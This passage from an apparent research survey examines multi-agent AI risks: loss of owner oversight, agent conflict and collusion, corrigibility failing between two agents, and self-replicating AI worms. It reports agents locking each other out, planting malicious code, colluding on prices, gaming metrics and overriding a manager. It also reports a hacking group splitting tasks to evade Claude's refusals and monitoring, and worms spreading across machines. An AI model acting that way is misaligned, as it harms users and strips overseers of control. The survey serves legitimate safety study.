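Critch's defenders can answer that the owners give up control themselves. At first the manager consults the board every week, but rivals that skip such meetings act faster. So the board tells the manager to decide more on its own, even though each board would prefer that they all slow down. The manager obeys, and its decisions drift a little further from what the board would have chosen.

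This explains a gradual loss of supervision better than it explains extinction. A manager that knows its work will kill its owners, and says nothing because they have stopped asking, is badly misaligned by any ordinary standard. So extinction does seem to require a serious alignment failure. Milder harms could follow from a less serious one, or even from an honest manager's work. For example, the manager might tell the board that a factory will poison a river in another country, and the board might tell it to go ahead.

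Even a company's owners have interests beyond its share price. A shareholder who lives beside the company's factory can make money from the shares while the factory's pollution harms their health. A manager that watches only the share price would have no reason to mention that harm.

### Can owners and states still pull the plug?

Shareholders can vote to sell or dissolve a company. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people who own a corporation run by AI agents would not normally let its assets serve the agents' private goals. Governments have stronger tools. They can tax a company, freeze its bank accounts, cut off its electricity or send the police. The largest states have gone to war over much less than their own survival, and there are few enough of them to negotiate a joint slowdown.

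Christiano expects investors to keep their shares on paper while AI advisers mislead them about how their money is being used. In one version of Critch's story, governments find they could shut down the production web only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

Both replies describe a late stage. Today a company that uses agents still needs human customers, a bank, electricity and courts that enforce its contracts, and a government can take any of these away. The danger is that governments keep putting off closing such companies, because each year of waiting is profitable and makes closure more expensive. If a hundred countries host them, a country that closes its own may only send the business abroad.

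Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. In these scenarios, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, although people have often resisted new technologies and changed their course. He also thinks people will react not only to what AI does but to what they expect it to do, much as frightened depositors can ruin a healthy bank. Serious conflict might therefore come well before AI runs the economy.

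Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect automated surveillance and policing to make protest less effective, and companies to use their profits to influence politics. Jedlička's objection still weakens any confident forecast of a smooth decline. It does not show that people would win, since resistance could come too late or start a war.

### What would count as evidence?

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of national output, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. If these figures rise, people are depending more on AI, but they may still be in control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that teams of humans and AI might win work while producing results that fit human values less well. This problem might appear earlier, because people will probably compete with such teams before they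 compete with independent agents.

The arguments would look stronger if companies that dropped human review kept outgrowing similar companies that retained it, year after year and in many industries. Other bad signs would be a steady fall in wages as a share of output, with no other income replacing them, or automated companies beginning to trade mostly with each other. The most worrying sign would be a company that carried on after its board or a court had ordered it to stop.

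The arguments would look weaker if human review slowed growth only slightly, or if customers learned to recognise honest agents and gave them more business. Governments could also provide good evidence against the arguments by closing some profitable agent-run companies without much disruption. Rising national income would not help settle the question, because both Christiano and his critics expect it.

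## What new failures appear when agents of many owners interact?

Developers and operators usually test an agent alone or with a simulated customer. Once customers, suppliers and competitors also use agents, much of what an agent reacts to comes from agents its testers have never seen.

Suppose one shop's pricing agent always charges 2% less than a rival shop, and the rival's agent always charges 10% more than the first shop. Either rule looks sensible if the other price stays fixed, so testing either agent alone would reveal no problem. But when the agents respond to each other, each round of changes multiplies the prices by 0.98 × 1.10 = 1.078, and a $20 kettle costs about $90 after 20 rounds.

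Testing agents together helps, but nobody can test every combination. A population of 10,000 agents contains about 50 million pairs, and operators keep changing their agents. Anderson found that developers' published reports on their models contain almost no tests of groups of agents, apart from Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests of Claude Opus 5.

A group of agents can also do something dangerous through steps that each look harmless. Anderson describes a hacking group, GTG-1002, that had Claude split a spying campaign into innocent-looking tasks for other copies of Claude to carry out. This got past both the model's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring.

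### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts multi-agent failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but fail to cooperate. Suppose two self-driving cars from different makers both try to let an ambulance pass on a narrow road. One pulls over to the left and the other to the right, so neither side is clear.

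Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Suppose thousands of patients each tell their own agent to get the next free appointment at a clinic. Every agent checks the booking site many times a second, the site crashes, and nobody gets an appointment.

In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete. The agents of two rival petrol stations, each told to maximise profit, might settle on the same high price and leave it there.

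All of these agents could be doing what their owners asked. Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning each agent with its owner doesn't prevent conflict if the owners' interests diverge. A shop that trains its own agent well is therefore still at risk from interactions between agents.

### Anthropic's experiments

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments that produced all three failures. To study conflict, the researchers told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The copies did not know about one another at first. The researchers did 120 four-hour runs per model.

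With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept killing rival programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent shutting the others out or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked out the rest.

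Some of the truces would have annoyed the agents' users. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest and keep the version that performed best, and the losers then abandoned their users' instructions. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that would favour Rust while being "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

Agents colluded even more easily. Three to eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price and resold it, each trying to maximise its own profit. In theory, sellers in this position undercut one another until the price is close to cost. With a private channel, the agents had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Banning private messages would therefore not be enough to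 stop pricing agents from colluding.

In another experiment, agents competed for a computer system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

In a test of miscoordination, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. Facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 runs. Groups of the other models chose correctly in only 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent given all the facts was right almost every time.

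Larger groups also struggled to build a computer game together. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code but merged few, often because they clashed. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and still got most of their changes merged.

### From one operator's agents to many

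All of these agents were Claude models run by one company. Anthropic expects agents in the wild to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and many will not be Claude. That should make it rarer for every agent to make the same bad move at once.

The owners' powers will differ too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems by how much authority the agents' owners share. If one organisation runs every agent, it can change or stop any of them. If several organisations use a marketplace with agreed rules, each controls only its own agents and relies on the rules to govern the rest. On the open internet, there may be no common rules.

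The pricing result probably applies best to agents with different owners, since each agent was already trying to maximise its own profit, as the agents of competing shops would. Copies of one model may be unusually good at predicting each other's next price, so a group of different models might collude more slowly.

The fight over the program applies less directly to agents from different firms, because they rarely have the power to lock each other out of the same machine, though they do share booking systems, marketplaces and public code. But when they do clash, the conflict may be harder to end. Anthropic's agents often ended a conflict by asking a human to step in, and agents from rival firms have no common boss to ask.

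Groups of agents with different owners may be even worse at pooling facts. Anthropic's agents all had the goal of a correct group choice, but a supplier's agent has a reason not to mention a fault in the supplier's product.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, provides evidence from agents that really have many owners. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) collected posts for 40 days and found 120,811 accounts that had posted, about 8% of the 1.5 million Moltbook claimed soon after its launch. The rest may have been silent accounts or ones opened in bulk.

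In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) studied how often agents told each other what to do. They searched 39,026 posts for words that tend to appear in instructions, such as "run", "must" and "steps", and found at least one in 18.4% of posts. Replies to these posts were more likely than replies to other posts to warn against something risky, although no human moderator was involved. Manik and Wang see this as an early sign that agents can enforce norms on each other.

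Their method was crude because the word list also includes "do", "use" and "should", so it would flag a post about which poets everyone should read. They also could not tell whether any agent had followed an instruction.

The larger study makes the warnings look less effective. Zerhoudi and colleagues analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments, and found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads, so a warning would rarely reach the agent that needed it. Only 3.3% of interactions were mutual, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Agents could downvote bad comments, but only 1,084 comments ever received a downvote. Leaked passwords for online services and descriptions of cyberattacks stayed up.

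Moltbook's design explains much of this behaviour. Agents join by installing an OpenClaw add-on that has them download a file of instructions from Moltbook every 30 minutes and follow it. Their behaviour changed immediately when Moltbook added a firm rule, such as a limit on posting, but they ignored advice to upvote good posts until it became a step in the checklist.

This is mildly reassuring, because the agents were mostly working through a list and showed little sign of forming a society with its own aims. But whoever controls the file can give the same orders to agents belonging to thousands of owners, and most of those owners have probably never read it.

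### Can harmful ideas spread between agents?

One agent can pass a harmful idea to another, such as that cheating on a task is acceptable because everyone does it. The Hugging Face break-in is only weak evidence of this, since the agents that copied others had probably been looking for ways to cheat already. Anderson says that Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied such spread directly and found the risk easy to mitigate for now. He adds that this finding may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would catch on among real agents.

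A defence can stop an idea from spreading even if it protects only some agents. Suppose each agent that adopts an idea passes it to 20 others, and 6% of them adopt it. Each adopter then produces 1.2 new adopters on average, so the idea spreads. If a third of all agents have a filter that blocks the idea, that number falls to 0.8 and the idea dies out.

A more persuasive idea would be much harder to stop. If 30% of the agents that received it adopted it, each adopter would produce six more, and more than five-sixths of all agents would need the filter to stop the spread. One company could install a filter on all its agents in a day, but 10,000 operators might never reach five-sixths. Anderson mentions work by Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) on associations that pass between models without appearing openly in the text. These would be much harder to block because a filter has to recognise an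 idea to stop it.

Agents also differ in how easily others can fool them. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent, but it could detect the lies by comparing reports. As the scout lied more, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' fell to about 62%. An operator who picks a cheaper model may therefore get one that other people's agents can deceive more easily.

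### Why agents that accept correction alone may refuse it together

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that two agents can each be corrigible alone but not together.

The starting point is a model with one agent and one person. Only the person knows whether an action is good. The agent can act at once, wait for the person's decision or switch itself off. Suppose the action is equally likely to gain $10 or lose $6. Acting at once is worth $2 on average. Waiting is worth $5, because the person will allow the gain and prevent the loss. An agent that wants a good result therefore has a reason to wait.

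The reason is weaker if the person makes mistakes. Suppose the agent's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the person is. The agent waits only if

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

so it stops waiting when it is confident enough in its own judgement.

Suppose a firm has two agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign, and a manager who can stop either campaign. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other one −0.48, with σ = 1 and β = 1. The limit is 0.5, so either agent would wait if the other were switched off. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60 and are worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ in total, where u₁ and u₂ are the values of running each campaign alone. The table shows the value each agent expects, with agent 1's figure first. "Acts" means the agent launches its campaign and overrides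 the manager.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If agent 2 acts, agent 1 also prefers to act, because waiting would risk letting the manager run only the other campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. If agent 2 waits, agent 1 still does slightly better by acting, and then agent 2 does better by acting too. So both agents override the manager, although each expects a better result if both wait.

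What matters is how much an agent's action adds to what the other agent is doing. If agent 2 acts, agent 1's campaign changes the total by

(0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂) − u₂ = 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂

Agent 1 believes that this change has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The limit for waiting is now only 0.16, so agent 1 acts. If the values of the two campaigns added up, agent 1 would change the total by u₁ whatever agent 2 did, and both agents would wait. Agrawal and colleagues found that corrigibility could break down under several other ways of combining the values.

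The same thing can happen between agents with different owners. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries whose agents both detect a threat to undersea cables. If both agents wait for approval, the governments can coordinate and each country gets 6. If both act without approval, each gets 3. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. With these numbers, an agent does better by acting if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to act. Distrust between the owners could be enough to make both agents skip approval.

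The agents in the model choose whichever action they expect to have the best outcome. An agent that always waits for approval, whatever the consequences, would not reason this way, though its owner might lose out to a rival whose agent acts sooner. The modeled agents also can't communicate, which might help them agree to wait. The proofs mostly concern two agents with one overseer, and Agrawal and colleagues expect several overseers to make the problem harder.

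Real models can reason similarly. During Anthropic's fight over the program, a Mythos Preview agent considered locking the others out. It recognised that this was very aggressive and might harm real colleagues, but weighed that against the prospect of "an infinite deploy war".

### Could general intelligence first appear in a network?

Agents that interact might also become far more capable together than any of them is alone. Tomašev and colleagues call their version of this idea the patchwork AGI hypothesis. In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could produce by itself. The first receives the request, asks the second to find company filings, the third to extract the figures and the fourth to analyse the trends, then writes the report. A large enough network of such agents might eventually handle almost any task that people can.

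Tomašev and colleagues' main argument is economic. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper agents that are good enough for particular jobs. Common communication standards then let these agents find and hire each other. The change could be gradual, or it could come suddenly with a better program for dividing up the work. To recognise it, the researchers suggest watching for networks that routinely solve a wide range of problems that no single member can solve.

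There are reasons to doubt the hypothesis. Owners will hire each other's agents only if that costs less than using a general model. If a specialist charges 1 cent for a job that a general model does for 4 cents, but finding the specialist and checking its work costs 5 cents, nobody will hire it. The hypothesis also relies partly on the limits of single models. Tomašev and colleagues note that most single models could not complete software tasks longer than three hours, but single agents now manage much longer ones. If that continues, one model may become general before any network does.

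Groups of agents have a mixed record so far. Anthropic had 45 copies of Mythos Preview search for security flaws together, and they found 266, while copies working separately found 21. But the group used about four times as much computing and could search more of the code. In the parts that both searched, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws for the same amount of computing. Both methods found only 12 of the same flaws, though, so the group did find some that the separate agents missed.

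Moltbook also shows that connecting many agents is not enough to make them collectively intelligent. But its agents had little reason to work together, and agents that pay each other for useful work might do much better.

### How experts ranked the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk from AI, including multi-agent risks. Over three rounds, the experts gave anonymous ratings, saw one another's ratings and reasons, and could revise their own. Each rated severity only for risks in areas they knew, and 109 said they had expertise in multi-agent risks.

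Multi-agent risks ranked outside the top five for severity and were not among the five most common answers when the experts named the three risks that worried them most. The top five for severity were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power, and false information. Still, the experts on average gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. A financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe.

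The ranking partly depends on how the survey divided up the risks. One expert called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk of their own. If a group of agents carried out a cyberattack, an expert might have counted it under cyberattacks. People who volunteer for such surveys may also worry about AI more than their colleagues do, which could raise all the ratings. The last round took place in November 2025, before Moltbook opened and Anthropic published its experiments, so the experts had much less evidence about how groups of agents behave than they would now.

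## Could agents keep running and spreading without an operator?

An agent can keep running after its owner loses interest in it, but only while it has computing power. An agent that uses a rented model stops when nobody pays the bill, and one that runs on a forgotten server stops when somebody unplugs the machine. To last longer, it would have to earn its own money or take computing power from other people.

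For now, it is hard for agents to earn enough to rent the chips they run on. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent of a data-centre chip that can run a small but capable model at $1 to $2 an hour, or about $720 to $1,440 a month. The businesses that researchers have handed to agents so far have lost money.

An agent could avoid paying for computing power by breaking into a computer and running a copy of itself there. That copy could then break into another computer. Security researchers call a program that spreads this way a worm. In 2017 the WannaCry worm reached hundreds of thousands of computers within days. An ordinary worm can use only the flaws its author chose in advance, so people can stop it by fixing those flaws, but an AI worm could look for a different weakness in each machine.

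### Spreading in the laboratory

In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on 86 tasks that self-replication might require, such as obtaining computing power. They found that the models did not yet pose a credible threat but were improving rapidly. By mid-2026, open-weight models could complete the whole process of self-replication under easy conditions.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm around an open-weight model and released it on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines. In 15 runs of seven days each, it spread to 20.4 machines on average. Only 44% of its attempts to take over a machine succeeded, but when one copy failed, others tried again. The worm could also use flaws made public after the model's training ended. It took full control in 41 of 67 attempts after reading public descriptions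 of these flaws.

The network was much easier to attack than a real one. The researchers had planted at least one flaw in every machine, no machine had antivirus software or an active firewall, and each could reach all the others. The researchers also gave the worm ready-made tools for installing itself.

The figure of 20.4 counts copies of the agent program, not of the model. In the main runs, every copy relied on a model that the researchers ran on a shared set of chips. In a separate test on machines with their own chips, the worm installed a working model in 22 of 32 attempts.

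Air and colleagues asked agents to copy both the model and the agent program to other machines. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B broke into a server and left a working copy of itself there in 33% of the runs in which it did not refuse the task. In another test, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in under three hours, with no human help after the first instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 could not copy its own weights, so the researchers had it install a Qwen model instead. It succeeded 81% of the time, up from 6% for Opus 4, released nine months earlier.

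Again, the researchers removed several obstacles. They gave the agent each target's address, and the targets all had suitable chips, one simple flaw and no other defences. They think finding such servers on the real internet is probably the main obstacle to spread. Success rates also fell along the chain. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. At 6%, a copy needs about 17 attempts on average to produce one more copy, and defenders may find it before it succeeds.

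Most computers lack the chips these tests required, so Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tried cheap household devices. They split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day, which a rented model can write in minutes.

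Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, also tested whether models could spread across eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but not complete the sequence.

No model in these tests could both spread and fit on household devices. GLM-5.2 was too large, so it directed the copying from a separate server, and the models that were small enough could not complete the copying. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and they think slow spread across cheap devices may become possible soon after. They called the timing a rough estimate, according to the Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

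The simulated devices also let the worm in without a password, so real devices would usually be harder to enter. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, pointed out that the researchers' own software had started the agents and told them to spread. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, in a post that Nolan quotes. His criticism is fair when applied to breaking into devices. It matters less for another of Anthropic's results, in which a model with only 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. A worm that can adapt to unfamiliar devices can spread to many more of them.

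### Has it happened outside a laboratory?

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a case of an AI model copying itself from machine to machine outside a laboratory. The break-in at Hugging Face was different because OpenAI was running the agents' model and could switch it off.

In all three sets of experiments, people told the agents to spread. Air and colleagues separate the ability to self-replicate from the tendency to try. They report that AISI's tests had found no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025, although success rates on its replication tasks had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. Other researchers have seen models try to copy themselves, but usually in situations designed to provoke it, such as when a model is told that its owners are about to replace it.

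The first population of agents without an operator is therefore more likely to start when someone releases it on purpose. One such person among millions of operators would be enough, and arresting that person would not stop the copies.

### How quickly would defenders have to remove the copies?

Zhou and Freeman expect a worm on cheap devices to take days to double. Suppose it doubles every three days. Its population then grows by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, each day. If defenders remove a fraction r of the copies each day, the population shrinks only when 1.26 × (1 − r) is less than 1, which means

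r > 1 − 2^(−1/3) ≈ 21%.

Small differences around this threshold greatly change how many devices end up infected. If 1,000 devices carry the worm and nobody removes it, about a million will carry it after 30 days. If defenders remove 15% of the copies each day, about 7,800 devices will carry it after 30 days, and if they remove 25%, about 180 will.

Slower growth makes the defenders' job much easier.

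| Time the population takes to double | Share defenders must remove each day |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% |
| 3 days | 21% |
| 1 week | 9% |
| 2 weeks | 5% |
| 30 days | 2% |

If every copy is equally likely to be removed next, a worm's population shrinks when defenders clear half of the existing copies in less time than the population takes to double. Air and colleagues cite a report by the security company Mandiant that puts the median time for a company to detect an intrusion at ten days. If companies removed a worm as soon as they detected it, that would be fast enough to shrink a population that doubles every two weeks, but not one that doubles every three days. Households would probably take longer, since few people check what their TV box is doing.

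Repairing machines helps more than cleaning them, because the worm can return to a cleaned machine that still has the flaw. If owners repair half of the vulnerable machines and the worm therefore finds new ones half as often, the share that defenders must remove each day drops from 21% to about 12%.

A worm might not keep doubling, however. In the experiment by Guan and colleagues, the number of infected machines grew in a roughly straight line at first, then more slowly as the easy targets ran out. The worm took about five days to reach half the network. Suppose a worm gains 100 machines a day however large it already is, and defenders remove 5% of the copies each day. The population will settle at about 2,000 and stay there, because defenders will then be removing 100 copies a day, as many as the worm adds.

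Clearing out the last copies can take a long time even when defenders are winning. If a million devices carry the worm that doubles every three days, and defenders remove 25% of the copies a day, it takes about eight months to get down to one. If defenders lose interest before then, the remaining copies can start spreading again.

### Copying a model or copying its instructions

An agent gets its abilities mostly from its model, but much of its character comes from text, such as its instructions, stated goals and saved notes. Either the model or the text could spread. The larger Qwen model that Air and colleagues tested takes up about 119 gigabytes, while a page or two of instructions might take up 10 kilobytes, about 12 million times less.

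Instructions can therefore spread to places where a model cannot. They fit in an email or on a web page, and the next agent can follow them using whatever model it already has. Guan and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration in which a piece of text spread between AI email assistants. Running such instructions requires no stolen chips, because the owners of the agents they reach already pay for the computing. Moltbook's agents regularly download and follow a shared file, which shows that many owners' agents will accept instructions from a common source.

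But a set of instructions depends on a model that somebody else may control. If most agents that follow it use rented models, a few developers can search their traffic for the text and block it. A different model may also refuse the instructions or carry them out badly. A worm that carries its own model avoids these controls, and people would have to remove it machine by machine.

Agents can also combine the two methods. In some runs, the agents Air and colleagues tested downloaded the model from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the first machine, although nobody had suggested this. An agent that can do this needs to copy only its program and instructions. As small open-weight models improve, instructions that once needed a rented model could run on models that no developer can switch off.

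### A nuisance or an evolving population?

People who expect self-spreading agents to be little more than a nuisance point mainly to the shortage of computing power. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them, Watkins, says that a model as powerful as Mythos could not currently spread this way because it needs too many resources. He worries more about criminals using agents to speed up ordinary cybercrime.

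This argument is strongest for the most dangerous models. A server that can run one is expensive, so its owner has good reason to notice when it slows down. The machines that nobody watches tend to be weak, and a model spread over 15 TV boxes needs a day to write what a rented model writes in minutes. Defenders can use much better models on much faster hardware. Still, even weak agents that spread this way can do costly damage. The NotPetya worm did over $10 billion of damage in 2017 without any AI.

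Those who are more worried think the population could change in ways nobody planned. Their best reason is that removing copies selects for the ones that are hardest to find. Suppose 1,000 copies double every three days and defenders remove 25% of them a day. One copy happens to be harder to detect, so defenders remove only 10% of its descendants a day. The population falls to about 220 in the first month, and the defenders seem to be winning. It then grows to about 1,900 by day 60, and nearly all of those copies are the harder-to-find kind.

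There is some evidence for the variation and inheritance this requires. In Anthropic's tests, small models could leave notes for later copies. Nolan reports that attempts to set up a model succeeded 45% of the time in the first generation and up to 84% of the time in later ones, although the models' parameters stayed the same. The worm that Guan and colleagues built could change its own code after taking over a machine. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, selection among reworded instructions was enough to produce agents that barely tried to solve their problems, which nobody had intended.

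However, computers normally copy files exactly, so a worm that copies itself without changes produces no variation for selection to act on. When an agent does rewrite its instructions or code, many of the changes will have no effect or will break the agent. Better notes can help a model use the abilities it has, but they can't make a small model as capable as a large one. Nobody has observed such a population for long. The worm in the 33-machine network reached at most seven generations, too few to show whether useful changes would keep building up.

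For now, the shortage of computing power seems to matter more. Today's small models struggle to spread even to devices without a password, and a population that cannot grow has little chance to evolve. That would change if small models could reliably break into well-equipped servers, because each success would give the population more computing power for the next attempt. The population could also switch to better open-weight models as they were released, and so improve much faster than through selection alone.

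## Can well-aligned AI systems protect against badly aligned ones?

People fighting a self-spreading worm can use better models than the worm does, on much faster hardware. Some researchers expect the same advantage to make proliferation manageable more generally. The strongest AI systems belong to a few large developers. If those developers are careful, defenders can use these systems to find software flaws before attackers do, spot attacks early and take business away from worse agents.

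### Is loss of control mainly a laboratory problem?

*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* (2025) draws on conversations with leading safety researchers in August 2024. Most of them worried much less about open-weight models than about models inside laboratories. Their usual reason was that the laboratories' private models are ahead, so a system that resists control should appear in a laboratory first. Before open-weight models caught up, the world would have time to react, and laboratories would stop publishing weights or governments would make them stop.

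The post calls this the view that loss of control is "mainly a labs problem" and raises four objections:

- A laboratory may keep quiet about what it finds. Anthropic probably made the strongest promises on disclosure, but even it promised only to publish summaries for models it had deployed, not for those still in development.
- Researchers have not agreed on what would count as a serious warning. Experiments had already caught models scheming and tampering with their own rewards, and experts disagreed about whether this mattered.
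- Other laboratories may go on publishing, and one is enough.
- Governments have not committed themselves to stepping in. Even a Californian bill with fairly modest rules for open models met fierce opposition from technology companies.

Claude Mythos Preview was a partial test in 2026, although the danger was hacking rather than loss of control. Anthropic noticed the danger, announced it and withheld the model from general release, which counts against the first objection. But other companies kept publishing weights, and nobody used the warning to stop the next release. About five months later, Zhipu had an open-weight model that, according to an American developer, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview.

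One safety researcher replied beneath the post that people are still better off if some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, have aligned their models or at least have them under control. Those models can help defend against attacks by misaligned ones and compete with them for resources and in research. The researcher didn't claim that this would be enough.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is more hopeful about defence. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (2026) quotes his reasoning. He imagined a minor laboratory publishing a model in 2028 that matched the best private model of early 2027. By then, he thought, an "army of superintelligences" would probably find and stop any terrorist group that tried to build a bioweapon with it, though he said he was not confident about this.

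The follow-up argues that such protection would need something close to worldwide surveillance of people who use open models. Few leaders in AI support that, and no country could impose it alone. It also argues that the dangers are arriving before the AI systems that could protect against them, since models can already help with some laboratory work on pathogens.

Much of this disagreement is about how fast AI improves. A six-month lead could be decisive if models go from matching human experts to far surpassing them in that time, but it matters little if they barely change. Kokotajlo's argument therefore works best if progress is extremely fast, but people would then also have the least time to correct a mistake in the strongest systems.

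### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano (2019) examines a more general reason for optimism in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that if a misaligned AI could use a strategy to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could copy it with an analogous strategy and gain about as much influence.

Suppose 100 groups each control 1% of the world's resources, and a misaligned AI runs one of them. If it finds a better way to make money, the other 99 copy it, and the AI still ends up with about 1%. If other groups can always copy a misaligned AI's strategies like this, people don't have to eliminate every misaligned system, as long as aligned systems hold most of the resources and are about as capable as the misaligned ones. Christiano meant this assumption as a premise for other arguments, and treated making it true as a goal for research.

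Copying the misaligned group's strategy does not help much when attack is cheaper than defence. Suppose the misaligned group can spend $1 million to do $1 billion of damage to everyone else. The other 99 groups could do the same, but that would only add to the damage. They need to prevent the attack, which may cost far more than $1 million. They also have more to lose, because they own 99% of the world's resources.

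Careful actors also accept limits that careless ones ignore. Suppose defenders can instantly clean any machine infected by a worm that doubles every three days, but only if its owner agrees, and half of owners never answer. Half of each day's new copies land on machines the defenders can't clean. However good the defenders' software is, the worm's daily growth falls only from 26% to about 13%, so it still doubles in under six days.

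Such limits may hardly matter in a slow competition between firms, but they matter much more in a conflict that lasts days, because the careful side may still be waiting for permission when the conflict is over.

Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, thought that deferring to the user could put an AI at a disadvantage. An AI that respects its user's wishes will also go along with many of the user's mistakes, and a misaligned AI can plan around them. Christiano replied that the user need not choose the strategy. Instead of telling the AI to start a car company, she can tell it to acquire influence that she can later use for whatever she wants. Dai objected that Christiano was relying on broad wishes to argue that the AI could compete, although his earlier argument that it would be safe had relied on much narrower ones, such as scheduling an appointment.

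Christiano said that the narrow descriptions applied to steps in training, and that the finished AI would learn from an even more capable one. That answers the charge of inconsistency, but it depends on a working training method, which a shop that wants to keep humans in charge today doesn't have. The shop has to choose whether its agent asks before every unusual refund.

Christiano worried that even if researchers know how to align AI, many people might hand their resources to a misaligned system because it seemed like a good idea at the time. The share of resources under aligned control would then shrink without any attack. The more operators there are, the harder it is to ensure that most choose well.

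### Software, biology and persuasion

The offence-defence balance is the amount of resources attackers need to succeed relative to what defenders need to stop them. It varies widely between kinds of attack, so a strong aligned model may protect people well against some attacks and poorly against others.

Defenders have a large advantage in software because they can find a flaw once and send the fix to every user. But an attacker may need only one flaw they missed. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and an attacker's model has a 20% chance of finding each. If defenders have fixed 90 of them, the attacker still has an 89% chance of finding at least one of the other ten. If they have fixed 99, the chance falls to 20%.

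Defenders can't count on a much stronger model to find every flaw that an attacker's weaker model could find, although it might. In Anthropic's test of Mythos Preview, the copies that searched together missed nine flaws that separate copies of the same model found.

Defenders can't protect eight billion people from a pathogen overnight, because vaccines take time to develop and make, while the pathogen spreads by itself. One commenter on *We Have No Plan* noted that an AI needs very little computing power to give someone clear instructions for a biological weapon and some help with laboratory errors. The large developers' advantage in chips therefore offers little protection against such weapons, although it might help against a hacking campaign with thousands of targets.

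An attacker still needs materials, equipment and skill, and defenders can make these harder to get. Defenders can also prepare without knowing which pathogen is coming. Masks and air filters work against many airborne diseases, and a stockpile of them remains useful when new AI models appear.

Protecting people from persuasion is different from patching software, because a warning works only if the person believes it. An honest agent can still help when a claim is easy to check. If the customer in the refund dispute had her own agent, it could read the shop's terms in seconds and tell her that the rule about opened packages does not exist. It would help less with a vague claim, or one that she wanted to believe. She would also have to decide which agent to trust, and a dishonest one can sound just as helpful.

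### Project Glasswing

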